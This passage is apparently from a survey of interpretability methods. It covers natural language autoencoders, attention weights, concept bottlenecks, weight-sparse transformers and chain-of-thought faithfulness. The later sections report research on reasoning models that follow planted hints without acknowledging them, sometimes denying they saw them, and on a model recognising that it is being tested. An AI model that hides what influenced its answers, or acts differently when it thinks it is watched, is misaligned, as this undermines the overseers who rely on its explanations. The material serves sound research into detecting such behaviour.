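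Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes with known correct descriptions. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. An independently trained reconstructor made little use of that wording. Fraser-Taliente's group found little sign of such codes in their own autoencoders, where paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected reconstruction. This check would catch a code that depends on exact wording, but it could miss one that depends on the meaning of a false statement, since a paraphrase keeps that meaning.

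The objection matters most for claims that nobody can check against the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to detect whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions that mentioned a test, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned one itself. The share of such transcripts fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic and when they steered the model's activations away from a direction for being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations differ in some way between tests and ordinary use, but point out that the results would be the same if the activations recorded that the prompts looked artificial rather than a belief about being tested. They also criticise Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for promising to turn "Claude's thoughts into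 text", which encourages readers to treat the output as testimony.

### One text, three answers

Another objection is that the verbalizer may merely infer the surrounding text. An activation contains much information about the words that led to it, so a verbalizer could reconstruct some of those words and comment on them, as any reader could. Fraser-Taliente's group found descriptions that quoted the input verbatim, though this was not the main pattern.

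Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the objection on four base models and three fine-tuned versions of each, trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. All three versions received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The researchers applied the base model's verbalizer to every token without retraining it. The descriptions named the version's own secret word at 12–25% of positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

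This is strong evidence that the descriptions can reveal information that isn't in the text. It doesn't show that most of their statements are true, and a word deliberately trained into a model may be unusually easy to detect. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using vectors that no single text produced. They combined activations arithmetically, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative position, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected answer ("queen" in this example), and almost none named the subtracted word.

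Other methods let researchers ask questions about an activation. Patchscopes inserts the activation into an unmodified language model, while LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a model to answer questions about it. Asking a question makes it easier to investigate a particular property, but the model can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed the scores of their own question-answering versions by up to ten percentage points. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use one model to reconstruct the source text from the activation without seeing the question, and another to answer from that text alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 0.61 out of 1 for recovering the gist and details of the source, against 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.03 for Patchscopes. The score measures recovery of the surrounding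 text, which is what the objection is about, so a high score shows what the activation retains of the input but not what the model has inferred from it.

### Classifying the two methods

Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders both explain representations, because both describe the information in an activation. A sentence from a natural language autoencoder, such as "The model expects to be penalised for even numbers", describes the state of one layer at one token, although it can sound like a reason for the model's answer. The researchers investigated separately whether that state affects the answer, by editing the description and changing the activations.

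The verbalizer that writes the sentences is a separately trained copy of the model, so they are not the model's own account of itself. Some related methods belong in other classes. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation. RECAP, Dingeto's proposed remedy for false descriptions, trains the network under study to keep chosen information easy for a simple probe to read, which makes the method closer to a self-explaining architecture. After this training, an independent probe on Pythia-160M, a small language model, could separate true statements about that information from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the training.

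## Architectures designed to explain themselves

RECAP changes a network's training so that people can read part of the network afterwards. The remaining class in Gilpin and colleagues' classification consists of networks designed from the start to be explainable. Some generate explanations in words. In the others, people can read part of the computation itself, such as a set of weights or a list of named values. Supporters argue that this second kind of explanation can't misdescribe the network because it is part of the network. Whether this is true depends on which part people can read and what the rest of the network does.

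### Attention weights

In a network with attention, learned weights control how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. The main dispute about reading these weights as explanations concerned recurrent networks, which read a text word by word (here in both directions) and produce a hidden vector hₜ for each word t. The attention layer combines these vectors:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), c = Σ αₜhₜ, ŷ = σ(θ · c).

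Each word gets a score, for example sₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q), where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned and Q represents a query, such as a question about the text. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A final layer with weights θ then takes the weighted average c as input, and σ converts the result into a probability. Gilpin and colleagues point out that attention weights show which information passes through the network, although they are not trained to serve as explanations.

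In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the effect of deleting the word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deletion. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

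They then kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for very different weights that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. Both kinds of change often made little difference. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. The exceptions included medical records that indicated diabetes, where a few words were decisive and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

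This can happen because the final score θ · c equals Σ αₜ(θ · hₜ), the weighted average of the scores that the words' vectors would get alone. In a recurrent network, every vector can carry information about the whole review. If each vector alone would score −4.6, any set of weights gives a final score of −4.6, which σ turns into 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the first model's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the first model's. They also tested whether attention was useful by forcing the weights to be equal, and they gave various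 sets of weights to a simple model that sees each word without its neighbours. The table shows F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Full model, learned weights | Full model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, full model's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
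| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The learned weights helped the simple model on every dataset, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights usually helped much less. On two datasets of news articles, equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones in the full model, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets as unsuitable for the dispute.

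They did find adversaries, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace's. On whole film reviews, one adversary kept an F1 score of 0.906 while its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a possible 0.69. But an adversary is a different network, so its attention weights are weak evidence about whether the original's weights describe the original. Jain and Wallace's shuffling is stronger evidence because it shows that the original network's output often doesn't depend on where its attention falls.

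Later work has not ended the dispute. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) failed to produce adversaries for question answering and for inference between sentences. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect and isolate a component of attention that has a causal role in the output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. An attention layer's weights show how much of each hidden vector enters the average but not what the vectors contain, so a heat map drawn over the words can mislead.

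### Disentangled representations, learned concepts and prototypes

Other designs try to make the contents of the vectors readable. The beta-VAE, one of the methods in the 2018 survey, learns a code z for each input x by maximising

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the input from its code. The second penalises the distance between q(z | x), the distribution of codes for that input, and p(z), a fixed distribution in which the dimensions are independent. With β = 1 this is an ordinary variational autoencoder, and a larger β favours independent dimensions more strongly. Gilpin and colleagues report that the method separates factors of variation remarkably well, and suggest testing such methods on artificial data whose true factors are known. But the objective doesn't specify which factor, such as size or colour, each dimension should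 represent, so people still have to work that out.

Self-explaining neural networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, begin with the linear model, in which each input contributes its value times a fixed weight. They keep this form but let the weights depend on the input:

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x).

Here hᵢ(x) is the strength of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its weight for this input. The concepts may be the raw inputs, or a network can learn them. When it learns them, a penalty favours a few concepts from which the network can reconstruct the input. People identify a learned concept by looking at the examples in which it is strongest. In a network for handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, as in a 7.

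The contributions always add up to the output, but this guarantees little, because the network that chooses the weights can be as complicated as any other. Suppose such a network learns network A's behaviour, with the sensors as its concepts. At (1,1) it could use the weights 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0, or 3 and −2, and be right each time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a training penalty,

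‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where J(x) contains the rates at which the concepts change with the input. The penalty is small when each weight matches the effect of a small change in its concept. At (1,1), A's gradient is 0 for both sensors, so a network with zero penalty would give both a weight of 0 and produce the 1 with a constant term.

The penalty lowered accuracy on handwritten digits only slightly, from 99.1% without it to 98.7% at its strongest setting. The explanations were also far more stable than those of LIME and SHAP when the input changed slightly.

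Prototype networks use stored examples in place of abstract concepts. The network learns a small set of prototypes and bases its prediction on how similar the input is to each. A person can see which prototypes affected the prediction and by how much. But if opaque layers process the image before the comparison, the person can't see why the network treats two images as similar. For example, a bird might match a prototype because of its beak or because of the branch it sits on.

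### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a prediction in two stages, ŷ = f(g(x)). The first stage, g, gives a score to each named concept, such as "bone spur" in a knee x-ray. The second stage, f, sees only those scores and predicts the final answer. The joint version trains both stages together by minimising

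L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where L_Y measures errors in the answer, L_C measures errors in each concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. The sequential version trains g first and then trains f on g's predictions. In the independent version, f learns from the true concepts.

Koh's group used two datasets. The first had 36,369 knee x-rays, which the models had to grade for arthritis from ten clinical concepts. The second had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. For comparison, the group also trained ordinary networks without concepts and tried to recover the concepts from them with linear probes.

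| Model | X-rays: error in grade (RMSE) | X-rays: error in concepts (RMSE) | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade, whereas a list of attributes leaves out some of what distinguishes 200 bird species. Concepts that a network learns on its own need not be the ones a doctor would use. The clinical concepts were no easier to recover from a self-explaining network than from an ordinary one, with a probe error of 0.68 for both.

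The main attraction of a bottleneck is that a person can correct it. Take a simplified second stage:

grade = 0.4 + 1.0 × (joint narrowing) + 1.5 × (bone spur).

If the first stage gives narrowing a score of 0.3 and bone spur a score of 0.9, the grade is 0.4 + 0.3 + 1.35 = 2.05, or 2 after rounding. If a radiologist then notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the grade becomes 0.7, which rounds to 1. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error on x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The second stage in these experiments was a small nonlinear network. Corrections helped less when the second stage was linear, and the researchers could not explain why.

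### Leakage

The correction works only if a concept's score means what its name says. Leakage occurs when the score carries other information as well. Suppose a jointly trained network gives "bone spur" a score of 0.51 for a mildly arthritic knee with a spur, and 0.99 for a severely arthritic knee with a spur. Both scores count as a correct "yes". But the second stage can recover the severity from the exact number:

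grade = 1 + 2 × (score − 0.51) / 0.48,

which gives 1 for the first knee and 3 for the second. Anyone told that the second knee got a high grade because of a bone spur would be misled, since the first knee has one too. Corrections also go wrong. If a radiologist confirms the spur in the mild case by raising its score from 0.51 to 1, the grade jumps to about 3.

Koh's group observed this kind of failure in a joint model trained on the x-rays with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. Leakage could explain this, but so could concepts that the model had learned badly. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also cautions that its results depend heavily on λ.

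Independent training partly solves this problem, because a second stage trained only on true concepts cannot learn to use extra information encoded in the concept scores. On the x-rays, the independent model did slightly worse than the others before any corrections, but best once all ten concepts had been corrected. A bottleneck may therefore gain some of its accuracy in ways that make its explanations worse.

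### Weight-sparse transformers

Designers can also leave the concepts unnamed and limit the network's connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron therefore had few input and output connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

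The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it when every other part of the network was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

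The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

One circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao's group predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. Correctly predicting an unfamiliar failure is much stronger evidence for the explanation than fitting the cases that suggested it. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

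Gao and colleagues found that removing more weights from a model of fixed size made it less capable, as measured by how well it predicts code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both capability and readability, but they could not maintain readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Reading a circuit also took about a day of a researcher's work, and they chose the three circuits they read by hand because these seemed simple.

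Some neurons in these circuits also responded to things outside the task. A weight could likewise have one role in a circuit and another elsewhere, so *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights across tasks. Gao's group also has preliminary results from training a sparse model to match both the activations and the outputs of an existing ordinary model. The sparse model is then a proxy for the original, so researchers have to check that the two agree.

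### Constraints on meaning and constraints on structure

A concept bottleneck constrains what certain values in the network mean, because they are trained to match labels that people supplied. Weight sparsity constrains the network's structure by limiting which parts may be connected. Additive formulas and attention layers also constrain structure, since they fix how values combine but not what the values represent.

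The two kinds of constraint can favour different networks. If a designer requires a hidden unit for "both sensors are on", network A qualifies and B does not, because B's hidden layer lacks that information. A penalty on the number of connections favours B, which needs no bias and has three weights between its sensors and hidden units, compared with four in A. B's units are easy to interpret, but they mean "the first sensor is on" and "only the second sensor is on", which are not the concepts the designer wanted.

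Constraints on meaning give people a familiar vocabulary, but they require labels and can allow leakage. Structural constraints need no labels and make the model's steps easier to trace, but people have to work out what the parts mean. Barez and colleagues list several newer structural methods alongside weight sparsity, including training that limits how many features are active or how much attention the model can use.

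### Language models built for readability

No short list of concepts covers everything a language model may write about, so designers have had to adapt both kinds of constraint. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng et al., 2026) sorts the designs by five principles.

| Principle | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with a clear mathematical meaning | B-cos language models, whose layers favour weights aligned with the input | Less flexible and slower to train |
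| Units that match human concepts | CB-LLM, a concept bottleneck with an extra unnamed pathway | Needs labels or gives up capacity |
| Separate parts for separate factors | Backpack models, which add up fixed vectors for the senses of words | Hard to keep the parts separate |
| Distinct modules | Mixture-of-experts models | Choosing and coordinating the modules |
| Few active connections | Weight-sparse transformers | Hard to train if the limit is strict |

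These designs vary widely in how much they reveal. In a Backpack model, people can inspect the sense vectors and the weight given to each, but a separate attention mechanism computes the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, people can see which modules processed a token, but each module is an ordinary network.

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is the largest recent example with named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) put a concept bottleneck between the transformer and its final layer. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The score for each possible output token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and from unnamed parts of the representation. Amplifying or suppressing a concept therefore changes the output in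 a known way.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, the penalty from the bottleneck stayed roughly constant, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and routed more of their output through them. This penalty is much smaller than that of weight sparsity, but the constraint is also much narrower, since the concept module contains only 4% of the parameters and the transformer that feeds it remains opaque. An exact sum can also leave most of a choice unexplained, for example when the named concepts add 0.4 to a token's score and the unnamed parts add 3.1.

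Steerling-8B also suits explanations based on inputs. It was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so a text with some words hidden is a normal input for it. This reduces the problem of unnatural inputs that affects occlusion and LIME.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes the ParityTransformer, which has bottlenecks inside its layers. It replaces a learned dictionary of features, whose memory requirements had kept such designs small, with a fixed rule that needs no parameters. It works at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a modest loss of performance.

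### Whether built-in explanations are faithful by construction

Gao and Meng's group call a design intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the answer. This requirement usefully excludes the idle copy of the first sensor in the three-unit version of network A.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that most self-explaining architectures constrain only part of the network, so the whole explanation isn't necessarily faithful. Its clearest example is the modular network, which answers a question by assembling a small program, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". The program is easy to read, but each step is an opaque network that may not perform the operation it is named after.

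The claim that these architectures are faithful by construction is correct for the arithmetic they show. An attention layer uses its weights, and a concept bottleneck computes its answer from its concept scores. But experiments are needed to determine what the scores mean and how the network arrived at them. Koh's group pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds. Using named attributes made the joint bottleneck more robust, but it still misidentified 48.2%, and someone who read only the attribute scores would not have known whether a bird's background had affected them.

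Designers add extra pathways because a fixed list of concepts leaves out useful information, but these pathways weaken the guarantee further. The model can use a concept through an extra pathway instead of through its named score, so correcting the score may not remove the concept's influence. CB-LLM's training is meant to prevent this by removing information about the named concepts from the extra pathway, though researchers again have to measure how well that works.

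### The argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. As Madsen and Lakkaraju's group summarise this position, nobody can guarantee that an explanation produced after training is faithful, and relying on a false one can have serious consequences. Rudin also argued that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate.

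In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue against proxies with a dilemma. If a simple proxy matched a black box completely, the black box would already be interpretable and would need no proxy. If the proxy doesn't match completely, it is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. This argument goes too far, because an explanation can be faithful without being complete. But a judge or a doctor usually can't tell what an explanation has left out, so the dilemma is still a good reason for caution when a mistake would be serious.

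The main reply is practical. According to Madsen and Lakkaraju's group, insurers and lenders mostly use explanations produced after training because they lack the expertise to build interpretable networks. That leaves them with ready-made networks or simple models such as decision trees, which are often less accurate. Defenders of interpretable models answer that this practice is short-sighted and that laws requiring explanations may force companies to change. The group is not convinced by either approach's record. It notes that several supposedly interpretable designs, including attention, turned out not to give faithful explanations. It suggests that explanations produced after training suit cases where people can check the result independently, as when chemists test a proposed drug in the laboratory.

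The evidence on accuracy varies by task. On the COMPAS data about defendants, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network reached 82.0%, against 78.5% for a simple logistic model, which was the easiest to read. On the knee x-rays, a concept bottleneck was as accurate as an ordinary network and let a radiologist correct it. Rudin's argument is most convincing in cases like the x-rays, where experts already agree on the relevant concepts, can label them for training and can check them for each patient. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because even with 33,000 named concepts, part of the output still comes from components that nobody has named.

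## Models that explain their answers in words

Other self-explaining networks write their explanations as sentences. These are the easiest explanations to read, because readers don't have to learn what a concept score or an attention weight means. But a network may write the sentence after producing its answer, in which case the sentence may have no effect on the answer, whereas a concept score in a bottleneck is used to compute the output, so changing the score can change the answer. How far people can rely on a written explanation therefore depends on how the network produced it.

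### Sentences written after the decision

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguish introspection, which explains how a network determined its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits the output ("because it has red eyes"). They built their system to produce justifications, not to report the network's processing, because they thought justifications would be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

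In their system, a classifier first names the species of bird in a photograph, choosing from 200 species with 84% accuracy. A recurrent network then writes a sentence, using the classifier's image features and the predicted species. Its training minimises

−Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀…wₜ, I, C) − λ E[p(C | w̃)],

where I is the image, C is the species, the words w come from a human-written sentence, and w̃ is a sentence that the network generates. The first term rewards sentences like those people wrote. For the second, a separate text classifier tries to identify the species from the generated sentence alone, and the generator gets a higher reward the more probable the text classifier finds the correct species. λ sets the weight of this reward. The generator sees the same image features as the classifier's final layer, but neither term rewards it for naming the features that decided the classification.

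The human-written sentences described each photograph, but their writers did not have to say why the bird belonged to its species. When the researchers gave the generator a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it described "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head", colours that were not in the picture. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a network that checks whether the attributes in a sentence appear in the image. This helps catch invented colours, but a sentence can be true of the bird and still have nothing to do with how the network classified it.

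Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system on 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, where 3 is the average for all five. A version that received only the species label, and so wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species, came second at 2.92. The differences are small, but they show that experts can rate a sentence fairly well even when the system that wrote it never saw the photograph.

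Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected explanations written by people to train their network. They asked people to complete a sentence about how they could tell what the person in a photograph was doing, and gathered 54,090 explanations for 18,030 photographs. A second dataset has 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about images. The network first produces an answer, then another part of it uses the answer, the question and the image to mark the relevant region and write a sentence of explanation. For example, when asked whether a meal is healthy, the network answers "no", marks a hot dog in the image and mentions it and its toppings in the explanation.

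Gilpin and colleagues point out that the network generates the explanation after it has made the decision. The decision is one of the inputs to the explanation, so the explanation depends on the decision and cannot have contributed to it. When Park's network wrongly answered "vacuuming", it highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and wrote a sentence to match. Gilpin's group warn that an unfaithful generator can write a reasonable sentence even if the network decided by unreasonable rules. An unreasonable sentence is also hard to interpret, because either the network or the generator may be at fault.

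Such sentences can still be useful. Park and colleagues showed people the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the network's answer, and asked them to guess whether the network had answered correctly. Half of the network's answers were right.

| | Questions about images | Activities in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| With a sentence and a marked region | 70.0% | 80.5% |

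However, a sentence written to fit an answer tends to reveal that answer. If the explanation mentions pushing a lawn mower, the network presumably answered "mowing lawn", and participants could compare that with the correct answer. The experiment is good evidence that the explanations match the answers, but it provides little evidence about how the network reached those answers.

Language models can also justify an answer afterwards, including one they did not give. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, collected questions that a model had got wrong, gave it the correct answers and had it write step-by-step explanations for them. This was a sensible way to produce worked examples meant to improve later answers. But the explanations support the correct answers, so they cannot describe how the model reached its original wrong ones.

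### A plausible sentence about an alarm

Suppose an output of 1 from network A or B rings an alarm, and a sentence generator receives the sensor readings and the output. With both sensors on, it writes "the alarm rang because sensor 1 fired". If someone switches sensor 1 off and leaves sensor 2 on, the alarm keeps ringing because both networks still output 1. The explanation sounds right because sensor 1 did fire and sensors set off alarms.

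The sentence describes the steps inside B much better than those inside A. In B, the unit that copies sensor 1 supplied the 1, while A counts the active sensors, which doesn't single out either one. The generator writes the same sentence for both networks because it receives only their inputs and outputs.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Each token the model generates becomes part of its input for the next one, so this reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a justification written afterward. But the model's activations may already determine the answer before it writes the first sentence, in which case the reasoning only justifies that answer.

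In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. They used a language model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and generated 100 samples of reasoning for each question. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what remained. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

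In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. Its answer here clearly depended on the written steps. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in those steps, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

To score a whole task, they plotted how often the altered reasoning still led to the original answer against where they had cut the reasoning or inserted the mistake. The score is the area above this curve. It is 0 if the alterations never change the answer, and it rises the more the answer depends on the reasoning. These are the results for six of the eight tasks.

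| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
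| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On the science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, probably because the model could already answer them without writing anything down. This would also explain why, on most tasks, the answers of larger and more capable models depended less on their reasoning. Whether reasoning improves accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences, though, because on the logic questions the answers depended on the reasoning fairly strongly while accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

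Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways that reasoning might improve answers other than through its plain meaning. The extra tokens might let the model do more computation, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which produced no gain in accuracy. The exact wording might carry a code that people cannot read, so they had a language model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. Both results are evidence against these explanations, but only for a model from 2023.

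### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even if the reasoning omits something important. Suppose a remark in the prompt biases a model towards option C, and the model then writes a weak argument for C that doesn't mention the remark. Deleting the argument might well change the answer, in which case the reasoning would pass Lanham's test despite the omission.

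To test such explanations, researchers add something to the prompt that is likely to influence the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), or prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On 13 reasoning tasks, this reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

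In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, acknowledge the hints they use. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor had indicated option A. If the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), research has also found cases in which such models denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably used.

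Reasoning models produce a block of thinking and then an answer, and many users read only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the thinking with the answer in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking only | 55.4% |
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.3% |
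| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

On average, the answers mentioned the hint in about a third of the cases, and the thinking mentioned it in nearly nine in ten. The rates varied widely between models and between types of hint. For some combinations of model and hint type, the hint was missing from the answer but present in the thinking more than 90% of the time.

The studies tested different models, and their methods differ in ways that affect the result, so they do not establish that reasoning models have become much more open about using hints since 2025. Studies usually use another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and two such models can give different verdicts on the same text. Models released in 2026 still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Several developers now show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning,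 which may omit a hint that the full text mentions.

Researchers also disagree about what it proves when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a chain of thought can still be faithful. This is plausible because a faithful account can be incomplete. For example, a model might rule out two of four options by sound reasoning, choose between the other two because of the hint, and write down only the reasoning. However, denying that the prompt contained a hint is false, and omitting the hint can be just as harmful if the reader needs to know about it. An auditor checking whether a model favours the user's opinion learns little from a chain of thought that leaves out that influence, even if the rest is accurate.

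A more basic limitation of hint tests is that they cover only influences that researchers have planted. If a model rarely acknowledges the hints, its stated reasoning is unreliable about that kind of influence, but even a model that usually acknowledges them may still omit influences that nobody thought to test.

### Training models to report their own computations

Ordinary training also rewards a language model for text that resembles human writing or that people prefer, not specifically for accurate descriptions of its internal steps. A model asked how it added two numbers may therefore describe the method taught in schools even if its activations show a different one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) tried to correct this by training models on explanations whose accuracy could be checked.

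They used existing interpretability methods as the source of correct answers, for three kinds of question.

- What kind of input activates this direction? The answers were descriptions of about 131,000 sparse autoencoder features per layer of Llama-3.1-8B, of which the researchers trained on a subset.
- If an activation is replaced with one from another prompt, does the output change, and to what? The researchers obtained the answers by activation patching. For example, they took an activation from "Rome is the capital of", substituted it into a run on "Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the model still answered "France".
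- If part of the prompt is removed, does the answer change, and to what? Here the researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and ran the model with and without it.

For the first two kinds of question, they inserted the direction or activation into the explaining model's input in place of a token. They trained copies of the model under study to give the correct answers. For comparison, they also trained a different model on the same answers. The first row below shows a language model's rating, out of 100, of how closely the descriptions matched the correct ones. The other rows show the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

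| Question | Model under study | Trained copy of that model | Different model, trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates a direction | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Effect of replacing an activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
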